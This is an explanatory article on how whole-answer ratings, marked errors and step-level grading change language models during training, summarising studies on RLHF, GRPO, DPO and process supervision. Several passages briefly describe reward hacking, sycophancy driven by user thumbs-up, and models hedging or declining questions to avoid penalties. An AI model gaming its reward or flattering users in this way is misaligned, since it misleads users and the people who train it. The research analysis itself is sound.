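# Whole-response ratings and targeted corrections in AI training: what each teaches and what else each changes

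## What a rating tells a model in training

Feedback on a language model's answers takes two broad forms. A whole-response rating is one judgement on a complete answer, such as a thumbs-down, a score or a preference between two answers. A targeted correction addresses part of an answer. The person marks the faulty sentence (localized feedback), or writes what was wrong with it or what it should have said (an explained correction). Developers train models on both, and both can have side effects, which are changes the person giving the feedback didn't ask for. The size of a side effect depends on what the person communicated and on the calculation that converts the feedback into a change in the model.

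A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule for assigning these probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities. A rating can therefore teach the model only by making some tokens more likely and others less likely, given the text before them.

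### From a rating to an update

The classic method of training a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. In mathematics and coding, a program that checks the result often replaces the reward model. Ratings can also come directly from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update whose reward signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

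The adjustment itself, the policy-gradient update, has a simple shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the token. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. $A_t$ is the advantage, or how much better or worse the answer scored than a baseline. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If approval counts as 1, disapproval as 0, and raters approve 70% of answers, the baseline is 0.7. A rejected answer then has an advantage of −0.7 and an approved one +0.3.

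The subscript on $A_t$ allows each token to have its own advantage, but the rater gave one number for the whole answer. Working out which parts of an answer earned its rating is the problem of credit assignment. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, handles it with a value model, which predicts at each token how the finished answer will score. If the prediction drops as a false sentence appears, the tokens in that sentence get most of the blame, so a whole-response rating does not have to affect every token equally. In practice, the value model is the weak point. It is usually about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, notes that a reward on the last token alone makes it harder to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

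The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes $G$ answers to one prompt, 64 in DeepSeek's own run, and each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the group:

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}\quad\text{for every token } t \text{ of answer } i$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) conclude that with a reward only at the end, the decisive reasoning step and the filler around it get identical credit. GRPO separates good answers from bad ones but does not distinguish between the parts of an answer. The model also learns nothing from a prompt if every answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

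Preference pairs allow a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, do without a separate reward model and train the policy on the pairs themselves. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

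where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has so far raised or lowered the log-probability of answer $y$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy stays tied to the frozen copy. The update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, harder when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token of the rejected answer again takes the same weight. There is one exception. Where both answers open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words are identical and cancel.

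### The KL penalty and reward hacking

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose ratings it imitates, and developers usually limit how far the policy may move in pursuit of its scores. The RLHF objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It is the average, over answers the policy now writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to the starting model's. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

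The penalty guards unevenly against side effects. It applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike, and because it averages over the policy's current answers, it weighs new habits more heavily than lost ones. Suppose a model stops using a phrase that used to appear in one answer in ten, while its other answers keep their relative frequencies. The penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If a phrase instead goes from one answer in a thousand to one in ten, the penalty is about 0.37. Lambert reports that many developers who train on checkable answers switch the penalty off.

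Reward hacking means earning a high score, or escaping a low one, without doing what the score was meant to measure. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the reward model's output. The score usually keeps rising while real quality improves for a time and then falls. Lambert considers some reward hacking unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. A stronger KL penalty reduces it but slows training.

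### What feedback can carry

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a binary rating supplies one bit per answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) object in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that such a score doesn't show which part of a long text contains which error. In one of their examples, a model asked for the three most common gases in the atmosphere answers nitrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide, when the third should be argon.

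A reader can give more or less detailed feedback on that answer. A thumbs-down shows that the answer was bad. Highlighting the words "carbon dioxide" shows where the fault is, and labelling them a factual error shows what kind of fault it is. Wu and colleagues' annotators chose between three kinds: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Writing that argon is more abundant than carbon dioxide explains why the sentence was wrong. A reader can give some of these details without the others. For instance, missing information has no place in the answer to highlight, and Wu and colleagues had annotators attach that label to the answer as a whole.

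In the training update, a judgment of good or bad sets the sign of the advantage, and the place it applies to determines which tokens receive that advantage. The kind of fault can determine which of several reward models is used. Wu and colleagues trained one for each of their categories, so they could weight the categories separately. The policy-gradient formula accepts only numbers, so it can't use a written reason directly. To use the wording, developers need another technique, such as self-distillation, which trains the model to answer without the feedback as it would after reading it.

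### One false sentence in five

Suppose the answer about the atmosphere has five sentences of 20 tokens each. The fourth wrongly names carbon dioxide as the third most common gas, the other four are correct, and the answer's advantage is −1. GRPO, like any method that gives an answer a single advantage, assigns −1 to all 100 tokens, including the 80 in the correct sentences, such as the one about nitrogen.

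If a person marks the fourth sentence, the developer can apply −1 to its 20 tokens and zero to the rest. The person can also explain what should replace the marked text. The penalty alone lowers the probability of "carbon dioxide" but doesn't favour argon over helium or over a vague phrase about other gases. A penalty can also make good answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) addresses this problem.

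The figure of 20 assumes that training applies the penalty only to the marked tokens, but common methods do not do this. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that scores every step of an answer and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. Ignoring normalization, a −1 on the fourth sentence would also apply to the three sentences before it, so it would reach 80 tokens, 60 of them faultless. The reason for this design is that earlier text can set up a later mistake. Wu and colleagues attach each sentence's reward to its last token and let PPO pass it backwards, with the value model's predictions moderating how much earlier tokens receive.

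A preference pair can also indicate which part of a response to change, even if nobody marks it. If a person rewrites only the fourth sentence and a developer trains on the two versions with DPO, the upward and downward pushes on the probabilities of the 60 opening tokens they share cancel exactly. The pushes on the fifth sentence cancel only partly, because its words follow different text in each version.

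### Where side effects appear

The clearest example of a side effect is the change to the 80 faultless tokens, which are in the same answer as the fault. A user who disliked one sentence may find that the others have changed too, or that the model has stopped producing a good opening.

A side effect can also appear on other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. People mean their feedback to apply to a certain set of prompts, but neither a thumbs-down nor a mark on a sentence specifies which ones. Someone who rejects an answer as too long may want a shorter answer to this question, to this sort of question, or to every question from now on. Reward models tend to apply feedback more broadly than the person intended. They learn whatever features distinguish approved answers from rejected ones, then use those features to score answers to every prompt, including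 prompts no person rated.

Finally, a rating can change the model's strategy. If training penalizes the false claim about carbon dioxide, the model can avoid the penalty by naming argon, but also by stopping after two gases, hedging all three, or declining the question. If the reward has no term for completeness, it doesn't favor naming argon over the alternatives. With thumbs-up data, agreeing with the user can be an easy way to raise the score, and OpenAI concluded that user feedback had probably added to the flattery in its 2025 update.

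Locating the fault more precisely does little to solve this. *CAPO* (2025) presents a method that lowers the reward only on tokens in reasoning steps judged wrong. The researchers found that a model could overfit to the step-level part of the reward, prioritizing long runs of simple, correct steps over solving the problem.

### When averaging repairs the damage

An advantage of −1 on 80 faultless tokens does less harm over a whole training run than a single answer suggests, because training uses many thousands of answers and a harmless phrase turns up in good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose the baseline approval is 0.7 and raters approve 70% of the answers that contain the phrase "by volume". Out of ten such answers, seven push the phrase up by 0.3 each and three push it down by 0.7 each. These sum to zero, so the phrase gets no push on average, even though nobody marked individual phrases.

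Now suppose the phrase tends to occur in answers that raters approve only 60% of the time, though it causes none of the disapproval. Over ten such answers, six approvals each push the phrase up by 0.3 and four disapprovals each push it down by 0.7. The total is −1.0, or an average of −0.1 each time the phrase appears.

GRPO removes this difference when it arises between prompts. For example, "by volume" may be common in answers to hard chemistry questions. If raters approve 60% of all answers to such a question, the baseline is 0.6 and the phrase's average score returns to zero. Differences within a prompt remain. If half the answers to one question contain the phrase and get 60% approval, while the other half lack it and get 80%, the average for the prompt is 0.7. The phrase again gets −0.1, or about −0.22 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of 0.46.

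Whether that push lowers the phrase's probability depends on the alternatives, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. If the phrase comes after the flaw, as a closing remark would, anything else the model might have written there would have received the same −0.1, and equal pushes on every alternative cancel out. Lambert gives the general rule that a term adds nothing to the expected update if it does not depend on which token the policy chose. If the phrase comes first and the model tends to go wrong after writing it, the alternatives average +0.1, and the phrase becomes less likely with each round, although no rater objected to it.

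Cancellation also takes many samples, since a batch contains the words the model happened to write and none of those it might have written. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) expresses the problem by supposing that each token $t$ contributed some unobservable amount $a_t$ to the advantage of its answer. The push on that token is then

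$$\Big(a_t+\sum_{\tau\neq t}a_\tau\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a token that made no difference, $a_t$ is zero and the entire push is credit or blame that belongs to other tokens. In a long answer, this misplaced credit or blame can vary far more than the token's own contribution. Larger groups help somewhat. Mishra and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with two, four and eight answers per prompt, and found that it learned faster with the larger groups.

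In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers at Hong Kong Baptist University, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University measured a case in which the imbalance within prompts persisted. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with tool calls, which are pieces of text that run a program and return its output. The reward depended only on the final answer. Models tend to try again after a call fails, and these retries were more common in attempts that ended with a wrong answer. The researchers prove that, on a prompt with both right and wrong attempts, tool-call tokens receive negative credit overall exactly when the wrong attempts contain more of them per turn, even if most attempts are right. That happened in most training batches. The negative credit also reached calls that had run correctly before the model made a mistake elsewhere.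 Averaging over tokens instead of attempts gave long failed attempts more weight, which turned the credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

Accuracy in that run rose at first and then fell below that of a reference that did not use tools. The model kept calling tools about as often as before, but a shrinking share of the calls ran successfully. The average push alone would have led one to expect the negative credit to eliminate tool use. To correct the problem, the researchers raised the advantage on tool-call tokens whenever its mean for a prompt was negative. They also compared rewards with and without tools on the same prompt, and retrained the model on calls from earlier attempts that had ended correctly. Mean accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.61 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 3.61 for one with 3 billion. Part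 of that gain may come from the extra practice on good calls, so it does not isolate the harm done by misplaced blame. Tests with components removed indicated that the advantage corrections and the practice both contributed.

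## Marking the faulty sentence instead of rating the whole answer

The direct remedy for misplaced blame is to have people mark the fault, as graders mark the wrong step in a mathematical solution. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2023 on two models with fewer than a billion parameters each, training GPT-2 large to write less toxic text and T5-large to answer questions from supplied passages. Their results are now dated, but later experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters have examined many of the same questions, and one of them isolates the effect of marking where the fault is more cleanly than the original did.

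### Turning marks into rewards

For question answering, Wu and colleagues use three reward models that score text at different lengths. The relevance model, which also covers repetition and incoherence, scores each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons). The factual model scores each sentence. Both give +1 to segments they classify as clean and −1 to those they classify as faulty. The completeness model scores the whole answer.

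Each reward goes to the last token of its segment, so that token $t$ receives

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ is the kind of error, $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the reward model's score, and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is the KL penalty, applied to each token.

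The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. If the false sentence about carbon dioxide has no commas, its last token receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 before the KL penalty, because the sentence is relevant but false. A relevant, true sentence of the same form receives +0.8.

### The same scorer at two densities

The toxicity experiment needed no annotators because an existing detector, Perspective, scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. GPT-2 large wrote continuations of at most 48 tokens to prompts known to elicit offensive text from it. In one run, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, Wu and colleagues queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence.

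Suppose the score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.1 after the second and 0.6 after the third. If empty text scores zero, the sentence rewards are −0.1, 0 and −0.5. They add up to −0.6, while the whole-response reward is 0.4. The two totals always differ by 1, so both runs rank finished texts identically. The sentence rewards add only the information that the third sentence accounts for 0.5 of the 0.6 penalty.

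Wu and colleagues measured toxicity by taking the highest toxicity score among four continuations of each test prompt, then averaging those scores over the prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a larger model, GPT-2 XL, assigns the text a higher probability.

| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
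| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Both kinds of reward reduced toxicity, but the sentence rewards did so in fewer training steps. The whole-response reward also made the text noticeably less fluent, a side effect that the sentence rewards nearly avoided.

This comparison nearly isolates the placement of the reward, but the two runs also used different KL penalties. Wu and colleagues tuned each run separately and chose a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They found that a heavier penalty makes text more fluent but more toxic, so the lighter penalty may explain part of the gap in toxicity. It can't explain the gap in fluency, because the sentence-reward run produced more fluent text despite its lighter penalty.

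In theory, where the reward is placed shouldn't matter, because a perfect value model would assign the same blame from a reward at the end of the answer. The gain therefore reflects how far the actual value model was from perfect. In this experiment, Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 base, a smaller model than the policy, to save memory.

### A different question for annotators

The question-answering experiment used human feedback. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer 2,853 more training questions. Annotators checked one answer per question against the passages. They highlighted errors, marked passage sentences containing information the answer had left out, and rewrote the answer to fix these problems. For comparison, the same group of annotators saw four answers to each question and said which they preferred in each of the six pairs. The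 researchers used these preferences to train a single reward model for a standard RLHF run.

The two trained models then answered 200 test questions. Annotators judged the answer from the model trained on marked errors better overall on 61 questions (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. That margin could easily arise by chance. On completeness, the same model won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors.

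Training on overall preferences reduced factual errors but again had a side effect, increasing irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. According to the relevance reward model, the share of sub-sentences free of these problems fell from 51.3% to 48.2%. Training on marked errors left the share unchanged at 51.3%.

These results are weaker evidence than the toxicity test about the effect of marking where errors are, because the two runs differed in several ways. Annotators answered different questions, and in one run they had definitions of each error. That run's policy also learned from three reward models instead of one. The reward models differed in quality too. The one trained on overall preferences picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own pairs. The factual model classified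 77.8% of sentences correctly, though always predicting "no error" would have been right for about 68% of its training sentences.

Wu and colleagues take the low figure for overall preferences as a sign that comparing whole long answers is ambiguous. If so, inaccurate scoring as well as a poorly placed reward held back the preference-trained policy. They could have separated the two explanations by adding up the three scores and giving the total as a reward on the last token, but their comparison did not include such a run.

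### How the reward models compete

The three reward models encourage different behavior in the policy. Suppose the policy copies a true but irrelevant sentence with two sub-sentences from a passage. With Wu and colleagues' weights, it gains 0.5 because the sentence is true and loses 0.3 for each irrelevant sub-sentence, for a total of −0.1. If the relevance weight were 0.2, the total would be +0.1 and copying would be rewarded. At 0.4, the total would be −0.3.

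Wu and colleagues trained models with all three weights. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a third. The share of relevant sub-sentences rose from 42.5% to 63.7%, while the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. Completeness also fell. These figures come from the reward models, but the same pattern appeared in 24 of 30 examples checked by hand.

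The conflict also appeared within a single run. Relevance improved quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. The factual reward rose throughout.

Removing a reward model altogether made the conflict more extreme. Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages, which made its answers about three-quarters longer. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly without using the passages and invented facts. Training on only the other two kinds of error reduced the share of its sentences that passed the factual check to 64.0%, from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning.

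When raters give overall preferences, each one decides how to weigh relevance against factual accuracy and completeness, and nobody records the decision. With separate reward models, the developer makes that decision once by setting the weights. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in training models to avoid unsupported claims in long answers. Strict rewards for supported claims reduced coverage of the points a useful answer should contain, while rewards for coverage alone left claims less well supported. A soft combination of rewards for support, coverage and relevance gave the best balance.

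### Location by itself on larger models

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested location more directly, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model wrote several answers to each of 8,046 questions, and an error detector called ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence true or false. For each question, the answer with the largest share of true sentences became the preferred answer in a pair, and the one with the smallest share the rejected answer.

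Mask-DPO changes the standard DPO calculation by leaving out the false sentences of the preferred answer and the true sentences of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{i\in \text{true}(y_w)} s_i(y_w)\;-\sum_{j\in \text{false}(y_l)} s_j(y_l)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of sentence $i$. If the answer about the atmosphere is the rejected one, training directly pushes down the probability of only its false sentence.

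Gu and colleagues trained the model with and without the mask and tested it on 177 questions about new topics. ANAH-v2 also counted the true and false sentences in the new answers.

| | True sentences | False sentences | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO on whole answers | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

Both versions eliminated most of the false sentences. The version without the mask produced 447 true sentences, down from the original model's 461, while the masked version produced 87 more than the original. This is what we would expect if whole-answer training suppressed true sentences along with false ones. The fall from 461 to 447 is too small to prove it, since the first figure comes from a single run, but the gap of about 100 true sentences between the two trained models is stronger evidence.

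This test is weakened by its use of ANAH-v2 both to supply the training labels and to judge the result. On FactScore, a separate method that breaks answers into facts and checks them, the masked version scored 25.6% and the unmasked one 23.4%. FactScore also counted almost the same number of correct facts per answer for the two, 5.90 and 5.71, compared with 5.95 for the original model. The masked version still scores higher, but most of the apparent recovery of true statements depends on ANAH-v2's judgments.

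Marking false sentences didn't prevent side effects either. When the masked model wrote biographies, a task absent from its training, the share of correct facts rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2 because the biographies contained fewer facts overall.

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison at a finer scale in machine translation. The researchers trained three models of up to 9 billion parameters with either one score per translation or a score for every token. Their scorer, xCOMET, marks stretches of text as minor, major or critical errors, and every word in a stretch gets the weight for that severity. This distinguishes a translation with several small slips from one with a serious mistranslation, even if both have an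 overall score of 70. The token scores produced better translations by automatic and human evaluation, and the average reward rose more steadily in training. The researchers designed their own severity weights because the standard ones used by human translation assessors worked less well.

No person marked the errors in either of these experiments. Some developers also derive local scores from judgements of whole responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a reward model that scores each sentence, then scores the answer as a weighted sum. People only compare whole answers, and training adjusts the sentence scores until the sums agree with their preferences. This model beat a response-level model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF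 in Language Model* (2025) reports gains from a similar method that scores short segments.

A reward model trained on whole-answer ratings has to infer which sentence mattered, and it can make the same mistake as the policy. If disliked answers usually have long introductions, it may wrongly learn to penalize the introductions. Reward models have other weaknesses on long answers too. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) planted errors at different points in long responses and found that reward models' performance varied with the position of the error and the length of the response.

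### Rewriting what people marked

A mark can also guide a rewrite, and the model can then be trained toward the better answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators highlighted the parts they liked or disliked and either chose reasons from a checklist, such as "It's too wordy", or wrote their own.

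The same model then received the marked answer and the reasons, with instructions to fix one disliked part at a time, from left to right. It could edit the surrounding words if a fix required it, but was told to keep the length about the same. An answer with four disliked parts produced a chain of five drafts. Each adjacent pair of drafts became a preference pair, with the later draft preferred. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked parts and 0.5 liked parts per answer.

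CH-Wang and colleagues compared this with several other ways of using the annotators' work. The A/B baseline trained on people's choices between two independent answers. Another version used only the first edit, and another paired the original answer with the final draft. Human judges compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, in 263 pairings altogether. The researchers summarized the results as Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

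$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

The model trained on every step scored 1634. The win rates below follow from the formula.

| Opponent | Elo rating | Implied win rate of the stepwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1383 | 81% |
| Llama trained to imitate the final drafts | 1377 | 81% |
| A/B preferences | 1465 | 73% |
| First edit only | 1525 | 65% |
| Original answer against final draft | 1612 | 53% |
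| Stepwise edits, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 52% |

The confidence interval for the difference from A/B training runs from 4 to 247 Elo points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. A larger comparison that used an AI judge gave a clearer result, with an implied win rate of 81%.

The advantage over A/B preferences could come from identifying the fault's location, explaining the reason for it, providing a better answer to learn from, or some combination of these. A/B training used comparisons between two answers the model had written unaided, while the other methods could use answers it had written after reading a person's reasons.

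Two of the other methods, training on stepwise pairs and training on pairs of original and final drafts, differ less. Both use the same marks and reasons, but only the stepwise pairs separate one correction from the next. Separating them added 22 Elo points, a benefit that CH-Wang and colleagues did not find statistically significant. For this model, most of the gain came from having the corrected answer, and little came from isolating each change in training.

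Splitting the corrections produces stepwise pairs whose two drafts are nearly identical, and training on these pairs with standard DPO sometimes made the model degenerate completely. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this by using APO-down, a variant better suited to such pairs. They also point out that an intermediate draft may be worse than the one before it, for instance if only half the answer is in a new style. They did not test the method on a frontier model.

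### Cost and agreement between annotators

Wu and colleagues' workers spent about 6 minutes per question, and earned about $1.65, whether they marked errors or gave preferences. In that time, the first group marked errors in one answer and rewrote it, while the second compared four answers. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to rank a pair of answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked the answers and explained their marks. Most of the time evidently went into reading the question and two long answers. The extra 36 seconds yielded about nine additional training pairs, though the researchers caution that different kinds of pairs may not be equally useful.

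Wu and colleagues had two workers annotate each of 300 answers. The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed much more often about whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%) or a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (83%). The researchers therefore trained their reward models on whole sentences and sub-sentences instead of the exact highlights. The workers also agreed 85% of the time about whether an answer was complete. That figure looks less impressive because annotators considered 75% of answers incomplete, and two people who chose "incomplete" at random 75% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time.

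When all four annotators marked the same 100 items, CH-Wang and colleagues found negligible agreement on exact passages and reasons. Agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers argue that the different marks don't amount to disagreement, because the annotators weren't asked to find every fault and might well accept one another's complaints. That is plausible for matters of taste, but we still don't know how many of the 1,303 corrections a second reader would have wanted.

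*JuICE* (2026), a test of how well AI judges spot cultural errors, added a second round of checking. Two native speakers first independently highlighted and explained errors in each response, and AI models proposed more. Each annotator then reviewed the other's marks, both reviewed the AI models' marks, and an error stayed in the data only if every human validator accepted it. The second round makes the marks more reliable but adds labour that the 6-minute and 455-second figures don't include.

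### When finer feedback does worse

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that more detailed feedback can produce a worse reward model. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4 for use as a phone background or on a T-shirt or slide. The coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The fine-grained models first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or faithful to the nouns in the prompt, then combined them into an overall score. The attributes described the whole image, so the experiment tested feedback about the kind of fault, not its location.

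The coarse model predicted people's ratings better with the same number of images, and its advantage grew with a fixed budget. If every label uses the same share of the budget, 1,200 labels cover 1,200 images with an overall rating, or 100 images with twelve attributes each. In practice, the time per label varied. When Collins and colleagues timed people comparing pairs of images, an overall preference took 53 seconds, while eight separate questions about image quality would have taken 186 seconds in total.

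The coarse model's advantage was less clear when each reward model chose among newly generated images. Raters preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. They were even less certain about some individual attributes. When asked which image was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time.

The result has several possible explanations. Other AI models supplied the attribute labels, and people might have labelled the images differently. The method for combining attributes may have been too simple, and averaging ratings across three uses may have hidden real differences. The attributes may also have been the wrong ones. Marketplaces run the same risk when they ask buyers to rate separate aspects of a sale.

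Collins and colleagues tested the last explanation by replacing the human ratings with an artificial rule. An image counted as good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A fine-grained model trained on those three attributes now beat the coarse one. Adding the other attributes helped little, and using only attributes outside the rule made the model much worse.

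The same distinction helps explain Wu and colleagues' mixed results. Their annotators marked predefined kinds of error, and the evaluation counted the same kinds, so the right attributes were known in advance. There, detailed feedback reduced factual errors and made answers more complete. When annotators instead chose the better answer by their own standards, its advantage shrank to 61 wins against 49.

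## Grading each step or only the final answer in mathematics

Whole-response ratings work best in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one. The rating is almost always right and takes little work, since nobody has to read the solution. But a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Researchers call grading only the final answer "outcome supervision" and grading every step, which is a form of localized feedback, "process supervision".

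### Right answers and sound reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared grading each step with grading only the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured two error rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems the model got wrong. The reasoning error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

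For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples, had it write its own solutions to the training problems, and trained it on those that reached the correct final answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

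The researchers built two reward models, both of which score a solution after every step. The first was trained on outcomes, so every step counted as correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. The second was trained on labels from annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. The second model started from the first one's parameters, so it had been trained on both kinds of label.

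| Training of the model | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

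Final-answer errors were nearly the same whether supervision covered each step or only the outcome, although outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question, while the human solutions ran to hundreds. Reasoning errors did differ. In one solution that reached the correct answer of 12 face masks, the outcome-trained model wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The reward did not penalize that sentence because it depended only on the final answer.

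The reasoning error rates are noisy because each model's rate rests on only 200 problems and annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators marked it wrong, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. Under the same two rules, the rate for the model trained on human solutions would be 4.8% and 18.0%.

Most surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model's judgements matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the final answer internally. When they trained a model on the solutions this reward model ranked highest, reasoning errors fell to 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the model trained on every solution with a right answer. Neither model had used human labels on steps,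 so the reward model had, in effect, learned to locate mistakes from labels on whole answers.

That probably depends on the subject. A wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so over many solutions the outcome is good evidence about the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this link may be weaker in other subjects.

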